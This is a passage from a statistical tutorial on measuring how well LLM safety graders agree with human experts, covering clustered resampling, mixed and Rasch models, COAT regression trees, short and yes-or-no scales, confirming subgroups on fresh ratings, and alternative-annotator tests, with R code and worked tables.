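Few clusters allow few possible shuffles. With eight chatbots in two groups of four, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70 = 0.029, as in the earlier example with eight items. After correction for three covariates it is 0.086, so the tree could never split.

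To get confidence intervals, the team can draw whole prompts at random with replacement and recalculate the limits each time. This also needs many clusters, which here are prompts. When Li and Ding resampled 30 batches, even the mixed model gave false alarms 18.2% of the time, compared with 6.0% to 8.2% with more batches.

**Clustered covariances.** The partykit package offers these for model-based trees, according to its manual, *A Toolkit for Recursive Partytioning*. A tree for bias alone would be:

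```r
tree <- lmtree(gap ~ language + topic + length, data = items,
               cluster = prompt, alpha = 0.025, minsize = 25)
```

A second tree with `spread` in place of `gap` would look for differences in spread. Setting `alpha` to 0.025 in both trees accounts for the two searches. The function accepts only one cluster variable, so it can't adjust for prompts and experts together. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the clusters over clustered standard errors. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors for comparisons between models but doesn't grow trees.

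**Crossed random effects.** A mixed-effects model can include prompts and experts at the same time. To compare topics, the team could extend the company's earlier model:

```r
fit <- lmer(difference ~ topic + (1 | answer) + (1 | prompt) +
              (1 | expert) + (1 | expert:topic), data = ratings)
```

The last term allows each expert's severity to vary by topic, and leaving it out can produce false positives. In *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects*, Hyun, Idu and colleagues (2024) simulated medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. The treatment had the same effect in two subgroups of patients, and they tested for a difference. When patients in the same clinic were more alike within a subgroup than across subgroups, a model with a single random effect per clinic found a false difference up to 47.2% of the time. Allowing the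 clinic effect to differ by subgroup lowered the rate to about 5%.

The choice of model also changed the result of a real trial with 12 clinics. The treatment's effect differed significantly between men and women under the simpler model (p = 0.01) but not under the more flexible one (p = 0.64).

The flexible model sometimes fails to estimate the extra variance, especially when that variance is small. In some simulations, it failed in up to 40% of data sets. With few experts, the test also needs a small-sample correction, like the one Hyun and colleagues used for their 12 clinics. And when separate panels rate each topic, the model can't separate an expert's general severity from their severity on that topic. The `lmer` command compares the bias of groups the team has already named. It doesn't search for groups or test for differences in spread.

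The coat package offers none of these four options directly. Its main function, in *R/coat.R*, has no argument for clusters or random effects. Setting `testtype = "MonteCarlo"` gives p-values from random shuffles, but these shuffle individual items, so they have the same problem as the default test. The manual by Hapfelmeier and colleagues describes the two-sample test as a comparison of independent groups. The confidence intervals in the package's plots have no option for resampling whole clusters.

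The `ctree` function in partykit has a `cluster` argument, which the manual labels "Highly experimental, use at your own risk." It shuffles items only within each cluster. *The libcoin Package* (Hothorn, 2023) gives the formulas, which calculate the expected value and covariance separately for each block and then add them up. The test is therefore suitable for a covariate such as length, which varies among the responses to a prompt. It can't detect a difference between topics when all ten responses to a prompt share the same topic, because shuffling them changes nothing.

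## When the scale is short, bounded or yes-or-no

Blood-flow and breathing monitors can produce almost any value in their range, but many graders give a whole number from 1 to 5, or a label of safe or unsafe. Karapetyan and colleagues designed COAT for metric measurements, and their simulations used continuous values. The tree's shuffling test still works on a short scale, but the limits of agreement may no longer contain 95% of differences, and the tree may split for reasons unrelated to how well the grader judges.

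### Less room at the ends of the scale

Two scores on a 1-to-5 scale can differ by four points only if one is 1 and the other is 5, so their mean has to be 3. If the mean is m, the largest possible difference is twice the distance from m to the nearer end of the scale. With whole-number scores, the upper half of the scale looks like this:

| Mean of the two scores | Possible differences |
|---|---|
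| 3 | 0, ±2, ±4 |
| 3.5 | ±1, ±3 |
| 4 | 0, ±2 |
| 4.5 | ±1 |
| 5 | 0 |

The differences have to shrink towards both ends, so a tree that can split on the mean score may do so for that reason alone. (Unequal noise can cause a false trend with the mean as well.)

Leaving out the mean doesn't solve the problem, because other covariates are also related to how harmful the responses are. Suppose a grader and an expert judge severity with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.8, and both round to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. The limits of agreement are ±2.34 on a topic where every response has a true severity of 3, but only ±1.45 on a topic where every response has a true severity of 1. With 150 single-rated responses on each topic, the tree would nearly always split on topic.

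The scores are closer together on the harmless topic because the scale hides any error that would take a score below 1, not because the grader is better at judging that topic. A team that trusted the grader more there could be misled by its score for the occasional harmful response, where the errors would be as large as on any other topic.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated AI-generated decisions for ten business scenarios, and the scores were near the top of the scale. A higher score means a better decision, so a negative difference means that Claude was harsher than the managers.

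| Criterion | Managers' mean | Grader's mean | Difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated constraints | 4.66 | 3.20 | −1.46 | 0.90 |
| Quality of justification | 4.45 | 3.30 | −1.15 | 0.92 |
| Agreement with the decision | 4.59 | 3.50 | −1.09 | 0.70 |
| Can be put into action | 4.61 | 4.10 | −0.51 | 0.53 |

Because the managers' average was 4.58, the grader could score at most about 0.4 points above it but more than 3 points below it. Symmetrical limits of agreement don't suit differences like these. The last criterion has the smallest gap but also the lowest correlation. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the low correlation to scores near the ceiling, which leave little variation to rank.

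Claude's scores were within one point of the managers' mean in 57.5% of the 40 comparisons. A grader that gave every decision a 5 would have averaged only 0.42 points above the managers, and would probably have been within one point nearly every time. But that grader would have been useless because it could not rank the decisions, whereas Claude's scores had an overall rank correlation of 0.72 with the managers' averages.

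### Yes-or-no labels

For yes-or-no labels, let 1 mean unsafe and 0 mean safe. Suppose only the grader flags 3% of items, only the expert flags 7%, and they agree on the rest. The differences are +1 for 3% of items, −1 for 7% and 0 for 90%, so

bias = 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04

variance = 0.03 + 0.07 − 0.04² = 0.0984

The standard deviation of the differences is 0.31, and the limits of agreement are −0.65 to +0.57. Zero is the only possible difference within these limits, so they contain 90% of the differences instead of 95%.

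A small increase in disagreement can greatly change the share of differences that fall within the limits. If the grader and the expert each account for half of the items that only one of them flags, a disagreement rate of 26% puts the limits just inside ±1, where they contain 74% of the differences. At 27%, the limits are just outside ±1 and contain all of them.

Repeated yes-or-no labels also violate the assumption that within-item variance is the same for every item. If a grader flags a response with probability p, the within-item variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a response it flags half the time and almost zero for one it almost always or almost never flags.

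With yes-or-no ratings, the tree tests whether items flagged only by the grader, or only by the expert, are more common in some groups. The difference between the ratings is the grader-only flag minus the expert-only flag, and its square is their sum, so testing the bias and the spread together tests both rates. Each subgroup should be reported with those two rates instead of limits of agreement. When such flags are rare, p-values from random shuffles are safer than the chi-square approximation.

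The rates can change even if the grader is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the expert is always right, and the grader misses 30% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones on every topic.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are unsafe | 2% | 40% |
| Only the grader flags | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Only the expert flags | 0.6% | 12.0% |
| Bias | +0.01 | −0.11 |
| Share of unsafe responses missed | 30% | 30% |
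| Share of safe responses wrongly flagged | 2% | 2% |

With enough data, the tree would split on topic because topic 2 contains more unsafe responses, even though the grader's error rates are the same for both topics (last two rows). To search for differences in the miss rate, a team can grow a tree only on responses that the expert labelled unsafe, with the grader's label as the outcome. The team can search for differences in the false-alarm rate by growing a similar tree on responses that the expert labelled safe.

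These error rates depend on good expert labels, especially when unsafe responses are rare. If 2% of responses are unsafe and the expert also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, about half of the expert's flags are mistakes. A perfect grader would then seem to miss about half of the unsafe responses.

### Counting the differences that matter

Hirsch, Keller and colleagues (2011), in *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation of the correspondence between physician*, compared doctors' and patients' ratings of the same consultation on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). One item asked whether the doctor had helped the patient to understand the information. Their cross-table of 506 pairs gives these differences, doctor minus patient:

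| Difference | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1 | 5 | 24 | 280 | 186 | 5 | 5 |

The limits of agreement are −1.02 to +1.71, so the ratings would fail if the acceptable difference were one point, even though 96.8% of the differences are within one point.

**Observed percentiles** avoid this problem. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences here are −1 and +1, both of which can occur. *Nonparametric Limits of Agreement in Method Comparison Studies* describes these percentiles as a common choice when neither transforming the data nor regression is suitable. They work poorly in small subgroups, because the 2.5th percentile of 25 differences is roughly the lowest one.

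**The share beyond the acceptable difference** answers the team's question more directly. Parker and colleagues call the share within it the coverage probability. In their comparison of breathing monitors, it was 63% for an acceptable difference of 5 breaths per minute, well below the 95% they wanted. They calculated it from a normal model:

coverage = 2Φ(δ/√MSD) − 1

Here δ is the acceptable difference, MSD is the mean squared difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a short scale, counting the differences within δ is better, because this formula would give 80% for the doctors and patients instead of the true 96.8%. Counts from small subgroups are still very uncertain. If 2 of 25 differences are too large, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such differences runs from 1% to 26%.

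Hirsch and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients agreed well, and that the weighted kappa of 0.01 is misleading because so many ratings were positive. That conclusion is too generous if the purpose is to find unhappy patients. Guessing "strongly agree" for every patient would have been within one point 98% of the time, slightly better than the doctors did. Ten patients gave neutral or negative ratings, and the doctors rated nine of those consultations positively. A safety grader could have the same weakness, so a team should report errors in each direction as well as the overall share of ratings that agree.

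With repeated ratings, the team can compare every grader score with every expert score for the same item and record the share of pairs in which the grader is too low and the share in which it is too high. One of the company's answers had grader scores of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 and expert scores of 4, 6 and 5. None of the 15 pairs differs by more than the acceptable 2 points. If the acceptable difference were 1 point, the grader would be too low in 4 of the 15. The team can grow a tree on the two shares:

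```r
tree <- ctree(too_low + too_high ~ language + topic + length,
              data = items,
              control = ctree_control(minbucket = 25, minsplit = 60))
```

For single yes-or-no labels, this gives the same test as the published COAT method, though it is not part of that method. On longer scales, it ignores differences within the acceptable range, so it may need more items to find a problem.

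A finer scale leaves more room for differences, but it doesn't always improve agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the average human and model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between tasks. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the result is about the range of numbers, not how many scores were available. A 0–5 scale with half points may be worth trying.

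**Adding up rubric points** also gives more possible scores. For example, ten yes-or-no criteria give a total from 0 to 10. But in a safety rating, nine harmless features can outweigh one dangerous instruction, so any criterion that could decide the rating on its own should have its own analysis.

### Models built for ordered categories

A many-facet Rasch model treats the scores as ordered categories. It estimates the quality of each item and the severity of each rater on an unbounded scale, then predicts how likely each score is. In the version used in Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the formula is

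log[P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

- θᵢ is the quality of item i.
- ρᵣ is the severity of rater r.
- δ_d is how hard it is to get a high score on criterion d.
- τ_c is the threshold between score c and the next one up.

The units are logits, or log-odds. If one rater is 1 logit more severe than another, their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 0.37 times the other rater's. The formula is for quality scores, where a strict rater gives lower marks. The sign of ρ would be reversed for harm scores, where a strict rater gives higher marks.

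The Rasch model accounts for the way differences between raters shrink near the ends of the scale. Suppose the thresholds on a 1-to-5 scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and two raters' severities are 0 and 1. Their average scores are 3.0 and 2.1 for an item with θ − δ = 0, and 4.9 and 4.8 for an item with θ − δ = 4. The gap shrinks from 0.87 points in the middle of the scale to 0.13 near the top, even though the raters' severities stay the same. A tree could split on this change, which the Rasch model already predicts.

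### An audit of essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this kind of model in a pre-registered audit of essay grading. Twelve LLMs from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for Brazil's national exam, which gives 0 to 200 points for each of five skills. Eleven of the LLMs also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already marked.

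On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient grader averaged 30 points above the human reference and the most severe averaged 189 below it, a range of 219 points out of 1,000. Yet all twelve graders had similar correlations with the reference, from 0.47 to 0.56. On the English essays, the graders' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1%. Eleven graders would span a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of their severity was still about 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

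Such differences matter a great deal at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the most severe graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human reference. Correcting the grader's average severity with 100 human-scored essays changed these figures to 10% and 16%. The grader then misclassified about a quarter of the essays, far fewer than before. The reference scores came from practice websites with no record of who had marked each essay, so some of these errors may be errors in the reference scores.

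A single severity term also did not capture the whole pattern, because the graders seemed to mark weak Portuguese essays too generously and strong ones too harshly. Noise in the human scores can create the same impression, so Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the graders with the other rater. The pattern remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth.

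The scores were more predictable than the model allows, with infit statistics between 0.11 and 0.78 when they should be close to 1. When a grader scores five skills in one call, its overall impression tends to affect every score, which is called a halo effect. In a follow-up test with six cheaper models, scoring each skill in a separate call cut the median correlation between the leftover errors from 0.31 to 0.16. A team that adds up rubric points has the same reason to use separate calls. Because of the poor fit, Sunkavalli treated the model as a description and checked its severity results against plain averages, which put the graders in the same order.

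### Cases that are hard for graders but not for people

Cong and colleagues used the errors of Rasch models to test whether people and graders find the same cases difficult. They took 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and had 17 small open-weight models rate them too. They fitted one Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the graders'. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute gaps between the actual and expected ratings. They call this average "residual hardness".

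Estimates of summary quality from people and graders had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the correlation for residual hardness was only 0.09. Using just the three expert raters and the seven larger graders raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the correlation for hardness at 0.09. Some of this contrast may be noise, since each hardness estimate uses only one criterion and each quality estimate uses four.

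The differences between criteria are more useful. The researchers counted a case as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for graders |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Checking a summary against its source was disproportionately hard for these graders, and the gap remained when the researchers removed raters who fitted the statistical model badly. The largest grader had only 14 billion parameters, so today's best models may not share this weakness. A case can also be hard for graders because they disagree with each other, so these figures don't show how far any one grader was from the experts.

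The researchers also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for automated graders, using the wording and length of the texts, counts of digits and negations, and the type of summary. Given one such case and one other case, their predictor ranked the pair correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those features might be reasonable covariates for a regression tree, but they explain only a little.

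### What a Rasch model gives up

A team using a Rasch model has to specify each subgroup it wants to check. To test whether its grader is more lenient in Portuguese, the team has to add a term for that grader in that language. A problem confined to long Portuguese answers on one topic needs another term. A regression tree can find such a combination without anyone specifying it first.

The basic model also has no separate term for spread, so if a grader is erratic on one topic but is as severe there on average as elsewhere, the problem appears only as poor fit. The severities are in logits, so the team has to convert them to scores before comparing them with an acceptable difference. Generalizability theory also requires the team to name the sources of variance in advance.

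A team can combine the two approaches by fitting a Rasch model to the grader and the experts together, then growing a tree on the grader's leftover errors. Dividing each error by the standard deviation the model predicts for that score would largely correct for the lack of room at the ends of the scale. Neither study tested this combination, so a team should first try it on simulated scores with no real subgroups, to see how often the tree splits anyway.

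## Checking a subgroup and deciding what to do about it

Suppose the company's tree splits its 100 answers by language. The grader has a bias of −0.05 on the 50 English answers and −0.75 on the 50 Portuguese ones (these numbers are also invented). Correcting the Portuguese scores straight away would be risky, because a tree can split by chance, and even a real difference is usually overestimated in the data used to find it.

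### How the tree performs on simulated data

Karapetyan and colleagues tested COAT for repeated ratings on simulated data sets of 50 to 300 subjects, with three ratings per method and five covariates. They ran each setting 5,000 times. When no covariate affected agreement, the tree split 3.6% to 5.2% of the data sets, depending on sample size and whether the ratings were paired. This is close to the intended rate of 5%, so the correction for multiple covariates works as it should.

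In other simulations, one covariate split the subjects into two equal groups. An ordinary tree did better than COAT when the groups differed only in bias, but it failed when they differed only in spread.

A tree can detect a difference and still put the cut in the wrong place, so the researchers also calculated the adjusted Rand index. For every pair of subjects, it checks whether the tree and the true grouping agree on keeping the two together or apart. It then corrects the share of agreeing pairs for chance:

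adjusted Rand index = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Random groupings score about 0 and a perfect grouping scores 1. COAT scored up to 0.9. With two equal halves, a tree that puts one subject in 40 on the wrong side of the cut scores about 0.9. An average of 0.9 over many data sets could also come from nearly perfect trees mixed with a few that never split, which score 0.

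The hardest simulation had three subgroups, defined by two covariates. One tree, grown on 300 subjects, came close to the truth:

| Subgroup | True bias and standard deviation | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First covariate up to 20, second below 100 | 5 and 4 | 4.64 and 4.15 |
| First covariate up to 20, second 100 or more | 7 and 4 | 6.99 and 3.85 |
| First covariate above 20 | 5 and 6 | 4.83 and 6.15 |

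(The paper's formula labels the 4 and the 6 as variances, but this example treats them as standard deviations.)

Earlier simulations show why Karapetyan and colleagues advise against the model-based version. When there were no real differences, it split only 1.3% of data sets with 50 subjects and 3.3% of those with 100, but 5.1% to 5.8% of those with 200 or more. The default version split 3.8% to 5.5% of data sets at every size up to 1,000 subjects. The model-based version was slightly better at detecting real differences.

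None of these simulations used a short scale, raters shared between subjects, clustered items or correlated covariates. Karapetyan and colleagues also call for tests with varying numbers of ratings per subject and more complex patterns of disagreement.

Covariates are often correlated in safety data, so a tree can split on the wrong one. Suppose only language affects the company's grader, with a gap in bias of 0.7 points, but Portuguese answers also tend to be longer, so language and length have a correlation of 0.8. With 100 answers, length would have the larger test statistic about one time in six, and the tree would split on length. The company should check whether long English answers have the same problem before deciding that length is the cause.

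### How many items a search needs

The chance of detecting a difference depends on the variances, so the company can't use the simulations to work out how many answers it needs. It can get a rough estimate from the test's large-sample formula. The next table assumes two equally common languages, three covariates, five grader runs and three experts per answer.

| Answers | Chance of detecting a gap in bias of 0.7 points | Chance of detecting limits of ±2.8 in one language and ±3.7 in the other |
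|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 100 | 65% | 50% |
| 200 | 95% | 85% |

A tree that doesn't split is therefore weak evidence that the grader is equally good everywhere. With 100 answers, it would miss the difference in spread about half the time. Lower branches are even less sensitive, because one split into equal halves leaves only 50 answers on each side. An uneven mix also makes detection harder. If only one answer in five were Portuguese, the chance of detecting the gap in bias with 100 answers would fall from 65% to just over 40%.

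### Significant and exploratory splits

Two splits in a tree can differ in how well the data support them. In a comparison of a finger cuff with a catheter in 51 heart patients, the tree split only on the mean measurement when every split had to be significant.

Karapetyan and colleagues then removed the mean measurement and set `alpha` to 1, which forces the tree to split. With readings from the first time point, the tree separated men from women and then divided the men at 79 kg. They describe the difference between the sexes as significant, but not the result for weight. With readings from all five time points, the tree split on sex, weight and age, but they warn that this result was not significant.

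The study included only eight women. With eight subjects, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate, so the women's limits of agreement could be twice as wide as they appear. According to the paper's discussion, sex, age and weight could alter agreement between the devices. Those are reasonable factors to test next, but doctors shouldn't choose a device based on that suggestion.

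The researchers also compared two groups that did not come from a tree, the 27 patients with vascular disease and the 24 without. The two-sample test found no significant difference in agreement (p = 0.705), but 51 patients are too few to show that the devices agree equally well in both groups.

### Why the first estimates exaggerate the gap

A team notices a subgroup because its numbers look unusual, which may be partly due to chance. Suppose the true gap between the languages is 0.4 points, and the estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of 0.22. With three covariates, the test would detect this gap about one time in five, mostly in samples where chance had made it look larger. When the test did detect the gap, the estimate would average about 0.7 points.

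A further problem with length and other numeric covariates is that choosing the best of many cuts favours cuts where chance has exaggerated the difference between the subgroups. This also exaggerates differences in spread, so agreement tends to look better than it is in the subgroup with narrow limits and worse than it is in the one with wide limits.

*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) describes this bias in trees that look for groups on which a prediction model does better or worse. The paper's remedy is to find the subgroups in one part of the data and estimate performance in the other. The company could hold back half of its answers for this, but its chance of finding the 0.7-point gap would then drop from 65% to 30%. The company would do better to search all 100 answers and collect new ones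 to check the result.

Small subgroups also give imprecise limits, even without any selection. Suppose the differences in a subgroup have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the upper limit at +1.96. With one rating per method, Zou's method gives these confidence intervals for that limit:

| Items in the subgroup | 95% confidence interval for the upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
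| 25 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 50 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

A team that accepts differences of up to 2 points might approve the grader for a subgroup of ten items because the estimated limit is 1.96, even though the true limit could easily be 3. Even with 100 items, an estimate this close to the threshold would not be enough to tell whether the true limit is below 2.

### Confirming the subgroup on fresh ratings

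To find out whether the difference between languages is real, the company can treat it as a hypothesis and collect new data:

1. Write down the exact groups, the test and the smallest difference that would matter. If the tree had split on length, this would include the cut-off in words.
2. Draw new answers to new prompts, with equal numbers in each group.
3. Assign experts who took no part in the first round to the answers at random.
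4. Run the same grader with the same prompt and settings.
5. Run the two-sample Bland-Altman test for bias and spread together. If it finds a difference, test each of them separately.
6. Calculate the bias and limits of agreement for each group from the new ratings only.

If the company reused the old prompts or experts, the same misunderstood prompt or the same expert's strictness about Portuguese answers could reproduce the gap and seem to confirm it.

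Because the company has repeated ratings, it can use the `ctree` command from earlier instead of `batest`, with language as the only covariate. Setting `alpha` to 1 makes the plot show the p-value whatever its size. If the first tree had suggested several subgroups, the company would need to correct for testing more than one.

The company should base the number of new answers on the smallest gap that would matter rather than on the first estimate of the gap, which is probably too large. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.7 points with the joint test, it would need about 95 answers. For a gap of 0.5 points, it would need about 190, or about 150 if it cared only about bias and committed to the bias test in advance.

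Suppose the company chooses 0.5 points and collects 100 new answers in each language, with three expert ratings per answer. These are the invented results:

| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the first data | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Bias in the new data | −0.10 | −0.55 |
| Limits of agreement in the new data | −2.99 to +2.79 | −3.44 to +2.34 |

The joint test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the difference is probably real. The estimate has shrunk from 0.70 to 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.74. The spread is the same in both languages.

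A result that wasn't significant would not necessarily mean that the grader was accurate enough on this subgroup. If the interval had run from −0.2 to +0.3, the company could have dropped the idea, because any gap would be smaller than 0.5. If it had run from −0.1 to +0.8, the company would have needed more answers, because the gap could still have been larger than 0.5.

### Choosing what to do

The right response depends on which part of the disagreement is large, so the company should break down the variance within each subgroup before it acts.

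| Finding in the new data | Likely response |
|---|---|
| A stable bias, with an acceptable spread | Correct the scores or revise the grader's criteria |
| High item-by-method variance | Have people review this kind of item |
| High variance between experts | Clarify the criteria and measure again |
| High variance between grader runs | Average several runs |

**Correcting a bias.** The company could add 0.55 to every Portuguese score. It should use this new estimate because the first one would have overcorrected by 0.2 points. It should also check that the bias is about the same for mild and severe answers, since one constant can't fix a grader that is lenient only on severe ones.

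In this case, the correction would not change any review decisions. The company's grader gives whole numbers, so a Portuguese answer with a score of 4 would move to 4.55, still below the review threshold of 5. The correction could make a difference only if the company averaged several runs, which can give scores such as 4.6.

Revising the grader's criteria, perhaps by adding Portuguese examples, might fix the cause. But it would also change the grader, so the company would have to measure the limits of agreement again.

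Sending answers to human reviewers makes sense where the grader's errors vary too much from answer to answer for a constant correction to fix. It helps only if experts agree with each other more closely than the grader agrees with them. The company's experts don't meet this condition, since the limits of agreement between any two of them are ±3.39.

**Clarifying the criteria** is the most promising option for the company. In the new data, the item-by-method variance is 0.57, the variance from the grader's noise is 0.10 and the variance between experts is 1.50. Even with the bias fully corrected, the limits fit within ±2 only if the total variance is about 1.04 or less. The variance between experts would therefore have to fall to about 0.37, a quarter of its present value. Clearer criteria are unlikely to reduce it that much, so the company will probably have to improve the grader as well.

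In the meantime, it could lower the threshold for human review. The present threshold of 5 allows for the grader being 2 points too low. A threshold of 4 allows for 3 points, which just covers the lower limit of −2.99 in English. A threshold of 3 allows for 4 points, which covers the lower limit of −3.44 in Portuguese. With a lower threshold, reviewers will read many more harmless answers.

### When the grader changes

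If the grader's model or prompt changes, the bias may shrink, grow or move to another kind of answer. When Nagl and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini as the main grader of German law exams, they had to check whether their conclusions still held. They scored every solution again, extended their comparison to six graders, and found no change in their broad conclusions about which groups of AI systems did best.

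Rechecking doesn't always require new expert ratings. The company can run the new grader on the 200 answers from the confirmation round and compare its scores with the experts' existing ratings. But if the company used those answers to improve the prompt, they are no longer a fair test, and it needs new ones. It should also keep adding recent answers, because the chatbot and its users will change too.

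The company should calculate the limits for all the main groups, including those where the old grader did well. A new model could be better in Portuguese but worse on medical questions. It could also have the same average bias but larger individual errors. In the law exams, marked on a 100-point scale, GPT-5.4-mini's average mark was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, but its marks for individual solutions were off by 10.8 points on average.

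### Whether a grader can replace an expert

Limits of agreement show whether a grader's scores are close enough to an expert's for a particular decision. A team that instead wants to know whether the grader would do the job at least as well as another expert can use the test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

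The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each item, it checks whether the grader or the absent expert is closer to the remaining experts' ratings. Let ρ_G be the share of items on which the grader is at least as close, and ρ_E the share on which the expert is at least as close. Ties count towards both. The grader beats that expert if the data show, after a correction for multiple tests, that

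ρ_G > ρ_E − ε

The margin ε lets a team accept a grader that does slightly worse than an expert, because the grader is cheaper. The winning rate is the share of experts that the grader beats, and the grader passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used this test, with no margin, on a grader for law exams. The grader took the lowest of three models' scores. Three legal experts independently scored 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. When each expert was left out in turn, the grader was closer than that expert to the mean of the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. It beat all three experts, for a winning rate of 1.00.

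This is good evidence that the grader could replace one of those experts, but it doesn't show that its scores were accurate enough for any particular purpose. The experts' own scores differed by 1.95 points on average. If those differences were roughly normally distributed, the limits of agreement between two experts would be about ±4.8 points on a ten-point scale. A grader can agree with the experts more closely than they agree with each other and still make large errors. The winning rate also doesn't show whether a grader is lenient or harsh. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more generous than Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the largest gaps between models and experts occurred where the experts disagreed most.

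The company's grader could pass this test even though it failed on its limits of agreement. Suppose three experts had each rated all 100 original answers, with the same variances as before. The grader would be closer to the other two experts than the left-out expert would be on about 55% of answers, and further away on 45%. With a margin of 0.20, it would usually pass. It can pass this test and fail the 2-point requirement because the experts would fail that requirement too.

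A grader that passes on one kind of item may fail on another. When Nagl and colleagues used the grade from each exam's author as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini beat three of five reviewers on solutions written by people but none on solutions written by AI systems. The winning rate was lower on the AI solutions for all six graders they tried. These results are uncertain because each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 of the solutions in the comparison, well below the recommended minimum of 50.

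The original test also needs experts who have rated the same items, which doesn't suit the company's design of three experts drawn from twelve. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the grader's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panels with alpha for the all-human ones. By default, the grader passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among the experts, it must stay above 0.56 with the grader.

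Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Four models passed on DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot conversations that members of the public had rated for safety, when each used its best prompt. When the researchers tested these four against each of 13 demographic groups of raters separately, only one passed in every group, and the other three failed in the Latinx group.

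Those groups consist of raters, but a team can divide the items the same way. The company could run the test on its 100 new Portuguese answers alone, to see whether the grader does as well there as another expert would. The test can't detect mistakes that the grader and the experts share. It also means little when the experts barely agree with each other, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human alpha is at least 0.2.
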